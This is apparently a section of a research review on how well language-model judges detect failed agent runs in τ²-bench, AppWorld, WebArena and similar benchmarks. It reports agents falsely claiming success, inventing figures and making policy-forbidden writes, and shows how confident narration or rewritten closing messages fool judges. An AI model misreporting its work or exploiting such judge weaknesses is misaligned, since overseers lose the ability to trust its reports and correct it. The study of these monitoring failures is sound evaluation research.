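The reverse experiment damages the recorded events to test whether the judge notices. *BabelJudge* starts with a correct trace and damages it in one of nine ways. Five affect the tool calls: a wrong argument value, a wrong tool name, an invented call, a missing argument or a nonsensical extra argument. The other four drop a reasoning step, alter a tool's result, cut the trace off halfway or pad it with repeated steps. The judge compares the damaged trace with the original, once in each order. It should prefer the original, so nobody has to label anything.

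*BabelJudge* can present agent traces with or without the agent's thoughts, so a researcher could measure whether fluent narration makes a judge miss a bad tool call. It warns that a judge may prefer "the smoother-sounding trajectory even when the tool arguments are wrong". But its experiments include no agent traces, so they don't test this. They cover one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judging short texts in four languages.

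The method also assumes that the damage always makes a trace worse. A wrong refund amount clearly does, but a missing reasoning step or an extra argument that the tool would ignore may not. Altering a tool's result by hand can also give the judge a clue that a real failure wouldn't provide, because later steps may no longer fit the result.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) has results for more recent judges, on the traces and reports of agents that research open-ended questions. A language model introduced one fault at one place and left everything else as it was, and two annotators checked each pair. The judge then scored the original and the damaged version separately. These are the percentages of pairs in which the original got the higher score:

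| Judge | Faults in reasoning (140 pairs) | Faults in tool use (132 pairs) | Faults in the report (200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |

These scores look worse than a coin toss, but that is the wrong comparison, because a tie counts as a miss. An older model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0% on reasoning faults, presumably because it kept giving both versions the same mark. A tie isn't always unreasonable, either, since one bad step in a long piece of research may barely affect its overall quality. Still, a developer who uses such scores to filter traces would let many of these faults through. Detection also depended heavily on the fault. GPT-5.4 caught 91% of the tool-use faults that the benchmark classes as structural,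 but only 37% of those it classes as failures of groundedness. (The structural figure rests on about 11 pairs, judging by the percentages.)

Mohammadi asked for a verdict on each run instead, and compared every faulty run with the clean run it came from. He also avoided mismatched results by replaying the whole run in his simulated support desk after editing a tool call, so the software produced every result in the log.

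The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, saw the full trace and had instructions to check each step. It flagged all 200 runs in which the fault left the agent's reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. The faults included refunds without an eligibility check and refunds of the wrong amount. Even a small model from 2024 can therefore catch such faults in a log of about six steps when instructed to check each one.

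The instruction affected what the model flagged. When Mohammadi showed the model the same steps but asked it to judge only the reply, the model still caught all 100 improper refunds. But it flagged only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.

The step-checking judge did much worse when the log was fine and the narration was false. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented claim to an otherwise correct reply, for example that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge flagged nine. Eight of those used the same wording about a voucher, and the judge caught only one of the other 42. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented claim in its explanation and accepted it. It had checked that the steps followed the procedure without checking whether they supported what the agent said.

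Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi let the same Qwen model run the support desk for 60 episodes. An automatic checker found faults in 13, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of them. In a rerun at the same time, it flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops.

The numbers are small, and one model served as both agent and judge, but the replies differ between the two groups. In the planted runs, the reply was that the agent was still looking into the matter. In the seven real failures that the judge passed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written as though the case was resolved.

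## Judges' verdicts compared with the recorded state

Experiments that rewrite an agent's account show that wording alone can change a judge's verdict, but they do not measure how often judges pass failed runs that nobody has edited. To measure that, a researcher can take unedited runs from a benchmark, hide the outcome check's result from the judge, and compare the judge's verdict with that result.

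Advani compared judges' verdicts with the recorded state for 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, in which agents from eight model families served simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Of these runs, 8,146 passed the outcome check. He added 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld.

### Labelling a false success

The τ²-bench score shows only whether a run met its success criteria, so Advani had to work out from the closing message whether the agent had claimed success. He wrote two lists of word patterns, one for claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and one for admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message matches only the first list, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

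The hand-labelled sample (kappa 0.86) shows that these patterns identify claims well, but not that the claims were false. The label relies on the outcome check for that, and a run can fail the check even though its closing message is true. Suppose an airline agent cancels a booking against policy and accurately reports that the reservation "has been cancelled". The run would still be labelled a false success.

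The check can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool-using agents, describes a τ²-bench run in which the agent made every expected change and the final database matched the goal. The benchmark marked the run as failed because the agent's answer lacked the figure 1,628, a total that wrongly included two bookings the customer had asked to cancel. The 616 false successes may therefore include runs in which the agent told the customer nothing untrue.

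In AppWorld, a false success is a run with "success" in the status field and failing unit tests, so Advani didn't need word patterns to identify one. He used only two of the four agent designs, because the other two write "success" every time they finish. The runs from the two he used included 1,425 false successes and 454 honest failures.

### How often agents claimed success falsely

The last three columns of this table give shares of the failed τ²-bench runs.

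| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

About one in ten airline and retail runs ended in a false success, compared with 15 of more than 4,000 telecom runs. The simulated telecom customer has its own tools and can see whether the phone works, so an agent might have less opportunity to claim a repair that didn't happen. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because τ²-bench has only one such domain and it differs from the others in many ways.

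One such difference is vocabulary. The list of claims mentions refunds, bookings and orders, so a telecom agent that wrongly wrote "your data should be working now" would match neither list, and the run would count as ambiguous. This can't account for the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would rise only to 21%.

The share of false successes also varied widely between models. They made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Advani found that in the written reasoning for its false successes, Qwen tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

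In AppWorld, agents reported success in 76% of the failed runs where they wrote a status. Another 1,042 runs by the same two agent designs stopped without a status. If all of those runs failed, the share falls to 49%, close to the airline and retail figures. These agents, built on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those claims were false, so the status field was very weak evidence of success.

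### What the judges could tell apart

For the judge test, Advani selected about 95 false successes and 105 true ones from τ²-bench and gave them to five judges in several forms. Each score below is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart.

| Judge | Whole trace | No closing message | No agent text | Checklist | Step by step | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.529 |
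| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 | – |

None of the 28 scores exceeds 0.65. With about 200 runs, each score is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction, so many of them are indistinguishable from chance and most of the differences between columns could be noise. (The ceiling of 0.65 applies only to false successes, which are the failures that look most like successes. It isn't a measure of how well these judges detect failure in general.)

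The results in the last column are the hardest to attribute to a lack of information. The specification listed the expected actions, along with the customer's scenario and the scoring criteria, so a judge could have checked those actions against the log almost mechanically. Yet none of the three judges that received it gained more than 0.06 from it.

Removing the agent's account helped the judges only slightly. Averaged over the five judges, AUROC rose by 0.03 without the closing message and by 0.02 without any agent text, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse in both cases. If judges had passed these runs mainly because they gave the account too much weight, removing it should have helped a lot. The results fit better with the explanation that the judges failed to find or interpret the evidence in the log.

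AUROC can't show whether removing the narration lowered a judge's false-pass rate, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the judge became stricter about every run, its false-pass rate would fall while its AUROC stayed the same. Advani doesn't report false-pass rates by condition. He also didn't test the two most useful changes together, which were giving the judge the list of expected actions and removing the narration. A judge with both changes ought to do well, and if its AUROC were still around 0.6, the problem would clearly be how it reads the log.

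To argue that narration influences the judges, Advani compares false successes with honest failures. In all 25 combinations of judge and prompt (leaving out the task specification), the judges gave honest failures higher failure scores than false successes, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30. Advani describes the judges as anti-correlated with the truth, but both groups failed, so neither order is wrong.

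Even when all of the agent's text was removed, the judges rated honest failures as much more likely to have failed. Presumably they noticed conspicuous log entries, such as the call that transfers a customer to a human. So these judges did read the log, at least when an entry clearly indicated a failure, whereas in a run like the airline refund the evidence is the absence of a call.

Telling the judges to use a checklist or go step by step made little difference. Mohammadi's small judge did far better with such an instruction, but it was checking short logs against a fixed procedure. In τ²-bench, whether an action was right can depend on a clause of the airline's policy or something the customer said ten messages earlier.

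Judges can also lean towards failing runs. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as a judge on 660 runs of the older τ-bench. The agent, a small Llama model, had succeeded in only 64 of them. The judge called 99% of the runs failures. Most of those verdicts were correct because about 90% of the runs had failed, but the judge's AUROC was 0.433, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Counting the steps in each run gave an AUROC of 0.716, because failed runs tended to be longer.

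Naagarajan and Streif argue that the transcript doesn't contain the verdict a judge is supposed to give, because success is a property of the final database and a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as an abandoned one. Their argument is right about the closing message but goes too far for the log, which records every successful write. The trace lacks the goal. A judge that knew the goal could work out the final state from the writes, though Advani's specification condition suggests that judges from 2024 and 2025 did this badly.

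### Call names without prose

In the AppWorld test, Advani gave three judges only lists of calls such as `GET /amazon/cart`, with no prose, call arguments or results, from 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. In a second condition he added the task, and in a third he also added a hint that GET calls only read data and can't complete a task that requires a change. The best score was 0.537, from GPT-4o with the task and the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.368 with the calls alone to 0.274 with the task and the hint.

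All 200 runs were failures, so "not completed" was always the right answer, and a judge that always gave it with the same confidence would score exactly 0.5. The low scores mean that the judges rated the honest failures worse than the others, but they don't show how many failures the judges passed. They therefore don't prove Advani's claim that judges fail even where there is no language to mislead them. He also concludes that judges take long sequences of calls as a sign of completion, but this is an interpretation of the same scores, so it is weak evidence about how judges behave without narration.

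Call names can sometimes prove that a task failed, but not that it succeeded. The names alone don't show what the task was. If a judge is also told that the user wanted to send money, a trace containing only GET calls proves that the task failed. But a call to `POST /amazon/orders` doesn't show what the agent ordered, how many it ordered or whether the order went through.

### Simple text classifiers

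Advani also trained three programs to separate false successes from true ones, and all three did far better than any judge. The simplest counts the words and word pairs in the closing message, gives less weight to those that occur in most runs (TF-IDF), and learns from labelled examples how strongly each one indicates a false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks that were not in its training data. A version that combined many small decision trees reached 0.83, as did DeBERTa, a neural language model with 184 million parameters.

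In his comparison, people who review 10% of runs would see 72% of the false successes if the decision-tree classifier selected the runs, and 13% if the best judge did. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged ten of every 100 runs would find only 22% of the false successes.

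The judge still does poorly after correcting for this. If it made the same errors on a set with 7% false successes, it would find about 16% of them when flagging a tenth of the runs. The classifier's recall figures fit an AUROC of about 0.9, so they appear to come from a test in which the training data included other runs of the same tasks. On new tasks, the classifier would find fewer than 72% of the false successes, but probably still many more than the judge.

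The classifier may also have partly learned the labelling patterns, because the labels come from words in the closing message, which the classifier reads. When Advani removed the 30 most informative words and phrases, AUROC dropped by only 0.001. Training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. He also points to AppWorld, where the labels don't depend on prose.

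These checks don't rule out that the AUROC partly reflects how runs end. By definition, a false success contains a claim and no hand-off, while a true success can end in any way, including a transfer to a human that the policy required. If half of the true successes also contain a claim and no hand-off, a rule that flags every such run would catch all the false successes and wrongly flag half of the true ones. Its AUROC would be 0.75, even though it uses no evidence that something went wrong. Removing 30 phrases out of 1,859 may not fix this, and removing the closing message doesn't, because the transfer call is still in the log.

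The AppWorld classifier, with an AUROC of 0.95, predicts whether an agent that has failed will admit it. Its test counts add up to the 1,879 failed runs, so it learned to separate false successes from honest failures without any examples of successful runs. A developer therefore can't use it to find out which runs failed. One of the strongest signs of an honest failure was that the agent sent its final status and then started work again.

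The τ²-bench classifiers lost much of their advantage over the judges in a new domain. When they were trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the word-counting classifier recovered to 0.83, while the decision-tree version got worse. Naagarajan and Streif scored runs by how far the agent's text was from that of known successes, and their AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when an open model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated customer.

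These classifiers transfer poorly because they learn which phrases accompanied failure in one set of runs and never compare a claim with a record. "Successfully" and "refund of" are among the most influential phrases for the decision-tree classifier, so the closing message in the airline refund run would probably affect its verdict. The same message would have the same effect if the agent had issued the refund.

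This may be good enough for choosing which runs a person should review. At the 10% setting, half of the flagged runs were false successes. But precision falls quickly as failures become rarer. Naagarajan and Streif calculated this effect for one of their detectors, which caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of good runs. About one in four of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and about one in sixteen if 1% did.

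### Rewriting only the closing message

In an appendix, Advani ran a small version of the experiment in *Gaming the Judge*. He had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the rest of each trace unchanged. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a message that the customer should see the refund within three to five business days. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had contained an explicit admission of failure. The decision-tree classifier changed its answer on 10 of the 50 runs.

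Advani concludes that the judges and the classifier are similarly vulnerable. But the rewriting turns an honest failure into a false success, so a judge is wrong to change its verdict to "completed", while the classifier is right to change its answer to "false success". The classifier's weakness is in the other 40 runs, where it didn't flag the newly false claim.

A single message changed 24% of the judges' verdicts, which is a substantial effect, though most verdicts stayed the same. These traces still contained the agents' earlier doubts and their transfer calls, whereas the larger experiment rewrote the agent's reasoning at every step.

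### Consistent and correct

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to trust a judge because it gives the same verdicts when run twice. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench 24 times each, 2,160 runs in all. GPT-4.1-mini then judged every run twice. Its input included the conversation, the tool calls and the customer's instructions, but not the policy or the correct end state.

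The judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of the runs but agreed with the outcome check on 56.2%. It passed 929 (92%) of the 1,007 runs that failed the check, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that succeeded. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with the check 53.4% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.07.

The high consistency comes mostly from passing nearly everything. Two graders that each passed 95% of runs at random would agree about 90% of the time.

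In one retail run, a legitimate change to an order was never made. The outcome check failed the run, but the judge, which read a polite conversation, passed it. Im had added a safeguard to some runs that required a second model to approve each write. This model saw only the first 800 characters of each tool result, and the order's status was at character 950, so the model kept rejecting the change.

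Norman and colleagues point out that a judge would be perfectly consistent and completely biased if it always chose the first reply. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 on consistency while clearly favouring replies in one position.

A better test is to make a small change that should alter the judge's verdict and see whether it does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compared such edits with harmless ones that didn't affect what the judge was assessing. Judges scored 0.945 for stability under the harmless edits but only 0.319 for responding to the meaningful ones. A developer who measures only stability doesn't learn whether the judge detects failures.

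### Forbidden writes and a two-question rule

Some airline tasks in τ²-bench require the agent to refuse a request. In one of Im's runs, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that doesn't qualify, and the agent cancels it anyway. The log contains the cancellation and the agent's closing message reports it truthfully, so a judge comparing the two would find no contradiction. The judge would also have to know that the policy forbids the cancellation to see the failure.

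Im compared the judges with a rule that checks, without a language model, whether the task called for a write and whether one occurred.

| | A write occurred | No write occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a write | Pass | Fail: missed action |
| Task calls for no write | Fail: forbidden write | Pass: correct refusal |

The benchmark's list of correct actions defines what the task required. The log records what the agent did, and a write counts if the tool returned no error. The airline refund run would fail as a missed action because the task required a flight change and the log has none.

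To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict or the correct actions. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes, and the original judge passed all of them, with or without the policy in its prompt. That judge had seen shortened traces, so Im repeated the test with complete ones and added stronger judges. The table gives the results with complete traces. Its error rates are estimates for all 2,160 runs, based on the human labels for whether the agent handled the task correctly.

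| Grader | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 89% | 0% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 79% | 8% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 |
| Write rule | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| Outcome check | 16% | 20% | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed forbidden writes in 6 of 11 cases. If those cases were a random sample, its true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. However, the sample wasn't random, because Im chose runs partly by how the graders had disagreed. Several of the 11 cases may also come from the same task.

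The claim that older judges pass most failures of this sort has broader support. The outcome check and the write rule both failed about 23% of the 2,160 runs, and the original judge passed 88% of those. These failures include missed actions as well as forbidden writes. The rule's perfect score on the 11 runs was guaranteed, because a run could count among them only if it contained a write that the task didn't call for, which is what the rule flags.

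GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer than any of the judges in Advani's test. Given the same traces, with the agent's narration included, it passed far fewer failed runs than GPT-4.1 did, but it also produced more false fails. This suggests that much of the older judges' leniency came from reading the evidence poorly, and that Advani's ceiling of 0.65 may not hold for current models.

Adding the policy barely affected the weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol reject almost everything, including 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators had judged correct in every respect. The policy gave it more grounds for failing a run without making it better at telling which ones applied. The annotators also found this difficult, and agreed less on whether the agent had followed the policy (kappa about 0.3) than on whether it had handled the task correctly (kappa 0.69).

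The write rule agreed with the human labels about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol did without the policy, with no significant difference between them. The annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data in 53 runs, and the rule caught 24 of these. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the rule would pass an agent that refunded $68 instead of $686.

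Im suggests that companies could use the rule on live traffic by specifying whether each type of request should lead to a write. That would work for requests the policy always allows or always forbids. But whether an airline may cancel a booking depends on the fare and the timing, so some cancellation requests should lead to a write and others to a refusal. Someone would have to apply the policy to each customer's case before using the rule, and that is a large part of what the developer wanted the judge to do.

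## Judges tested on traces labelled by experts

Even when nobody has specified a task's correct outcome, a domain expert can read the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. The expert can accept a good answer that the benchmark's designer didn't think of, and can point to the step where a failed run went wrong. Several research groups have collected labels from experts and tested judges against them.

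### What expert labels cost

The most obvious drawback of expert labelling is the time it takes. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators mark every error in 148 traces of agents that answered research questions or fixed software. Marking a trace took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours per trace. At that rate, the whole set would take about 275 hours.

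Experts also disagree with each other. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs of web agents and had six researchers who work on such agents judge whether each run succeeded. A second expert also judged one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time. The experts passed about 42% of that agent's runs, so the kappa would be roughly 0.78.

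Deshpande and colleagues measured agreement less directly, by having reviewers check existing labels. The reviewers changed the labels on 5% to 6% of spans (a span is a single call to a model or a tool). This method probably overstates agreement, because reviewers may keep a label they would not have chosen themselves. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) found mistakes that remained after the review. According to one label, an agent had repeated a search with an empty query. The agent had actually searched twice with real queries, and had simplified the second on the search tool's advice.

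Some annotators get help from models. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave annotators the official solutions, along with labels from three language models, because pilot studies had shown that single steps were hard to label. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). A separate group then labelled 100 traces without the models' labels and agreed with the original annotators on 84%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels made the work easier and probably didn't bias it much. But the lower agreement could also mean that the models' labels had led the original annotators to the same answers, so the test doesn't rule out a larger bias.

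Experts may also be swayed by the agent's narration. Lù and colleagues' experts saw the agent's reasoning beside each screenshot, and none of these studies had people label traces with the narration hidden. If a false claim persuades both the expert and the judge, the study will count the judge's pass as correct, so false-pass rates measured against expert labels could be too low. A second expert doesn't help much, because they read the same claim. Lù and colleagues' experts could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough, but those in *TRAIL* checked nothing outside the trace.

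### Whole-run verdicts on web tasks

Lù and colleagues collected runs from agents built on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks ranging from online shopping to IT administration. They tested 12 judges on 1,106 of these runs. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts.

False-pass rates were lower because most of the runs had failed. The experts passed about 27% of the runs. The published figures imply that GPT-4o, the most precise judge, wrongly passed 106 of the 811 failed runs, or 13%.

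On WebArena, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the experts' on about 81% of runs, for a kappa of about 0.62. This agreement was well above chance, but GPT-4o was less reliable than a second expert.

Its errors favoured some agents over others. Across all the benchmarks, it overestimated the success rate of the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL by 9 points and that of the Llama agent by half a point. On WebArena it ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, although the experts put the GPT-4o agent 9 points ahead. (The benchmarks' own outcome checks erred in the other direction, failing 44% of the runs that the experts had passed.)

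The experts also judged whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating itself. GPT-4o did well on repetition, with 97% recall and 80% precision. It did very badly on side effects, flagging roughly 860 runs when the experts had found them in about 72, and only 8% of its flags were right. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but recognising a side effect requires knowing what an action changed and whether the user wanted that change.

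### Did the judges believe the agents?

Most of these judges received the agent's reasoning, its actions and the final page, as a screenshot or as text. They didn't see the earlier pages, so they relied heavily on the agent's account of them.

Lù and colleagues varied what one judge, GPT-4o mini, saw of the final page. The false-pass rates below follow from their precision and recall.

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate | Repetitive runs caught |
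|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 61% | 74% | 17% | 59% |
| Text | 62% | 86% | 20% | 46% |
| Screenshot | 65% | 78% | 16% | 19% |
| Text and screenshot | 62% | 82% | 18% | 17% |

Seeing the page helped the judge recognise successes, but it barely changed how many failures the judge passed. That could be because the judge had already accepted the agent's account, but it could equally be because a small model couldn't interpret the page. The last column somewhat supports the second explanation, because adding a screenshot made the judge much worse at noticing repeated actions, even though it could still read them in the same list.

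When Llama 3.3 judged traces from the agent's reasoning, its actions and the final page, its false-pass rate was about 14%. In another judge, Llama 3.3 received model-written summaries of how the page had changed, apparently without the reasoning, and its false-pass rate was about 27%. Removing the reasoning doesn't guarantee better verdicts, but the comparison is rough because the two judges also had different prompts and scoring scales.

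In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the one requested, and the judge agreed. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim as its reason for passing the run. Both errors seem to come from the judge trusting the agent's own account of what it did.

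The judge also made two other kinds of error. In one, an agent that was supposed to buy cereal put it in the cart and told the user it had found the cheapest one. The judge wrote that the agent had bought the cereal, which the agent had never claimed. In the other, the answer to a question about travel time was on the screen, but the agent reported that the task was impossible. The judge noticed the answer and ignored the agent's report.

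Lù and colleagues conclude that judges easily agree with an agent's reasoning even when it is wrong, but they don't count how often each kind of error occurred. Expert labels alone can't show whether the narration caused a false pass, so the rewriting experiment in *Gaming the Judge*, done partly on these same runs, is stronger evidence.

### Newer judges and plausible failures

The judges in that first study are now old. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on runs in which agents did office work, financial analysis, robotics and other tasks using written procedures called skills. Test programs, not experts, produced the labels, which avoids the problem of persuadable annotators but means that any faults in the programs carry over to the labels.

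The test set has 203 runs, of which 47 succeeded. These error rates follow from the published precision and recall:

| Judge | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rubric | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools and files | 67% | 19% |
| The same, with refined instructions | 46% | 28% |

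These rates are far worse than GPT-4o's 13% on web tasks, even though the judges are newer and the share of successful runs is similar. One likely reason is that the failures are harder to spot. The experts found repetitive loops in about half of the web runs, and it is easy to see that an agent that keeps clicking a disabled button has not finished. Han and colleagues kept only tasks at which agents sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, which would tend to leave failed runs that look much like successful ones.

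They also removed overlong traces and condensed the rest, so length is a less convincing explanation here than elsewhere. But this doesn't show that narration caused the judges' errors, because nobody tested the effect of changing or removing the agents' accounts. A judge can also pass a faulty file because it lacks knowledge of what to check.

The last row supports this reading. Han and colleagues had a model study the judge's mistakes on other tasks and repeatedly revise the judge's instructions. The instructions told the judge to plan which evidence to inspect and record what it found before deciding. Accuracy rose by 14.8 points to 58.6%. Part of the gain came from the judge becoming stricter, since false fails also rose and a judge that marked every run as a failure would have scored 77%. Balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, rose by only 6.6 points.

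### Finding the error in a long trace

Deshpande and colleagues asked judges to name the span where each error in a trace occurred and assign the error to one of more than 20 categories, such as a wrong tool or a fabricated result. This is harder than deciding whether a run succeeded. In 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the span and the category right 18.3% of the time on traces from GAIA, a set of research questions, and 5.0% of the time on traces from SWE-bench.

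This figure doesn't mean that judges would pass 89% of failed runs, because a judge could miss a minor error and still give the right verdict on the run. About 42% of the labelled errors were formatting mistakes or departures from instructions, and many of those had little effect. Madvil and colleagues point out that the annotators still gave perfect overall scores to three traces with labelled errors.

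Length was probably part of the difficulty. The SWE-bench traces averaged over 600,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Scores also tended to be lower on longer traces, with a correlation of −0.29 for naming both span and category and −0.38 for naming the span. These correlations are modest, and longer traces may come from harder tasks.

The results by category give little support to the idea that the agent's narration was the main problem. If judges had mostly been taking the agent at its word, statements it made without evidence should have been among the hardest errors to find. Every model found some of these, with F1 scores from 0.14 to 0.59, but nearly all the models scored zero on errors where the agent lost track of earlier context or instructions.

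### One span at a time

Madvil and colleagues tried to solve the length problem by judging each span separately. They work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software, and were testing its framework. A judge reads the input and output of each model or tool call, gives scores from 1 to 5 and writes a short explanation. Other judges look across an agent's steps for problems such as repeated calls or an incomplete answer. Another model then converts the results into *TRAIL*'s categories.

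GPT-5.4 did much better within this framework than when it read whole traces:

| Measure | GAIA, whole trace | GAIA, framework | SWE-bench, whole trace | SWE-bench, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category (F1) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |
| Span | 0.292 | 0.823 | 0.070 | 0.860 |
| Span and category | 0.146 | 0.616 | 0.014 | 0.638 |

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method, not the model's ability, is the bottleneck. The comparison holds the model constant, so the old 11% wasn't a limit on what judges can do. But the two lower rows overstate the gain, because they show the share of reported errors that were correct, with no penalty for errors the judge missed. The F1 scores, which account for missed errors, rose by about 26% and 38%.

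The scores for whole traces are also suspiciously low. By *TRAIL*'s published counts, 39% of GAIA spans and 19% of SWE-bench spans contain an error, so a judge that picked spans at random should score above 0.292 on GAIA and 0.070 on SWE-bench. GPT-5.4 may often have detected an error but given the identifier of a neighbouring span. This is easy to do because the human labels can be inconsistent. When one agent repeatedly sent a malformed call, the annotators blamed the tool's span twice and then the model's span for the same mistake. In a framework that judges one span at a time, the span is already fixed, so some of the framework's advantage may come from giving the right identifier rather than from detecting more errors.

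Splitting up the trace can also make a judge rely more on narration. In one GAIA run, the agent had to find airflow figures for two items in a YouTube video. It never found them and gave invented numbers as its final answer. The judge that scored spans separately praised the agent in one span because it "responsibly provided approximate values", and in the last span it called the invented numbers correct. It still gave both spans 2 out of 5, which looks like a failing score. The judge that looked across the agent's steps found that no tool had returned the figures and called the answer fabricated.

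A judge given only one span has less text to search, but it may have nothing to compare the agent's claim with. For example, the closing message in the airline refund run would look fine on its own.

### A label for every step

Fan and colleagues' benchmark covers 1,000 traces and 8,509 steps, from τ²-bench, GAIA and two other sets of tasks. Annotators marked each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. After a mistake, they also marked later steps that depended on it as harmful, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

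The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. It found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of traces. About 63% of all steps were helpful, so a judge that approved every step would label about 63% correctly, which is better than several of the smaller models did.

Even the strongest models called too many steps helpful. They may have given too much credit to confident narration, or they may simply have missed the mistakes. Fan and colleagues report that judges missed small factual errors in long texts and also rejected correct steps for breaking rules that did not exist.

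On the longest quarter of traces in each set, accuracy on steps fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. Length seems to matter, though long traces differ from short ones in other ways. In three of the four sets, failed runs were longer than successful ones, and they also contained many more harmful steps. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could add harmless material to short traces and have the models label them again.

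### Reviewing the judge's reasons

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had three data scientists review the explanations judges wrote for flagging a step. The 225 traces came from τ-bench's shop tasks and from data-analysis tasks, and the judges were versions of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. For each flag, a reviewer decided whether the judge was right about both the place and the reason, right about the place only, or wrong to raise it.

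About 88% of the strongest judge's flags marked the right step, and about 65% gave the right reason. So its explanation was wrong or inadequate for roughly a quarter of the steps it flagged correctly. A developer who compared only the flags with human labels would overestimate how reliable the judge's explanations were, and could fix the wrong problem.

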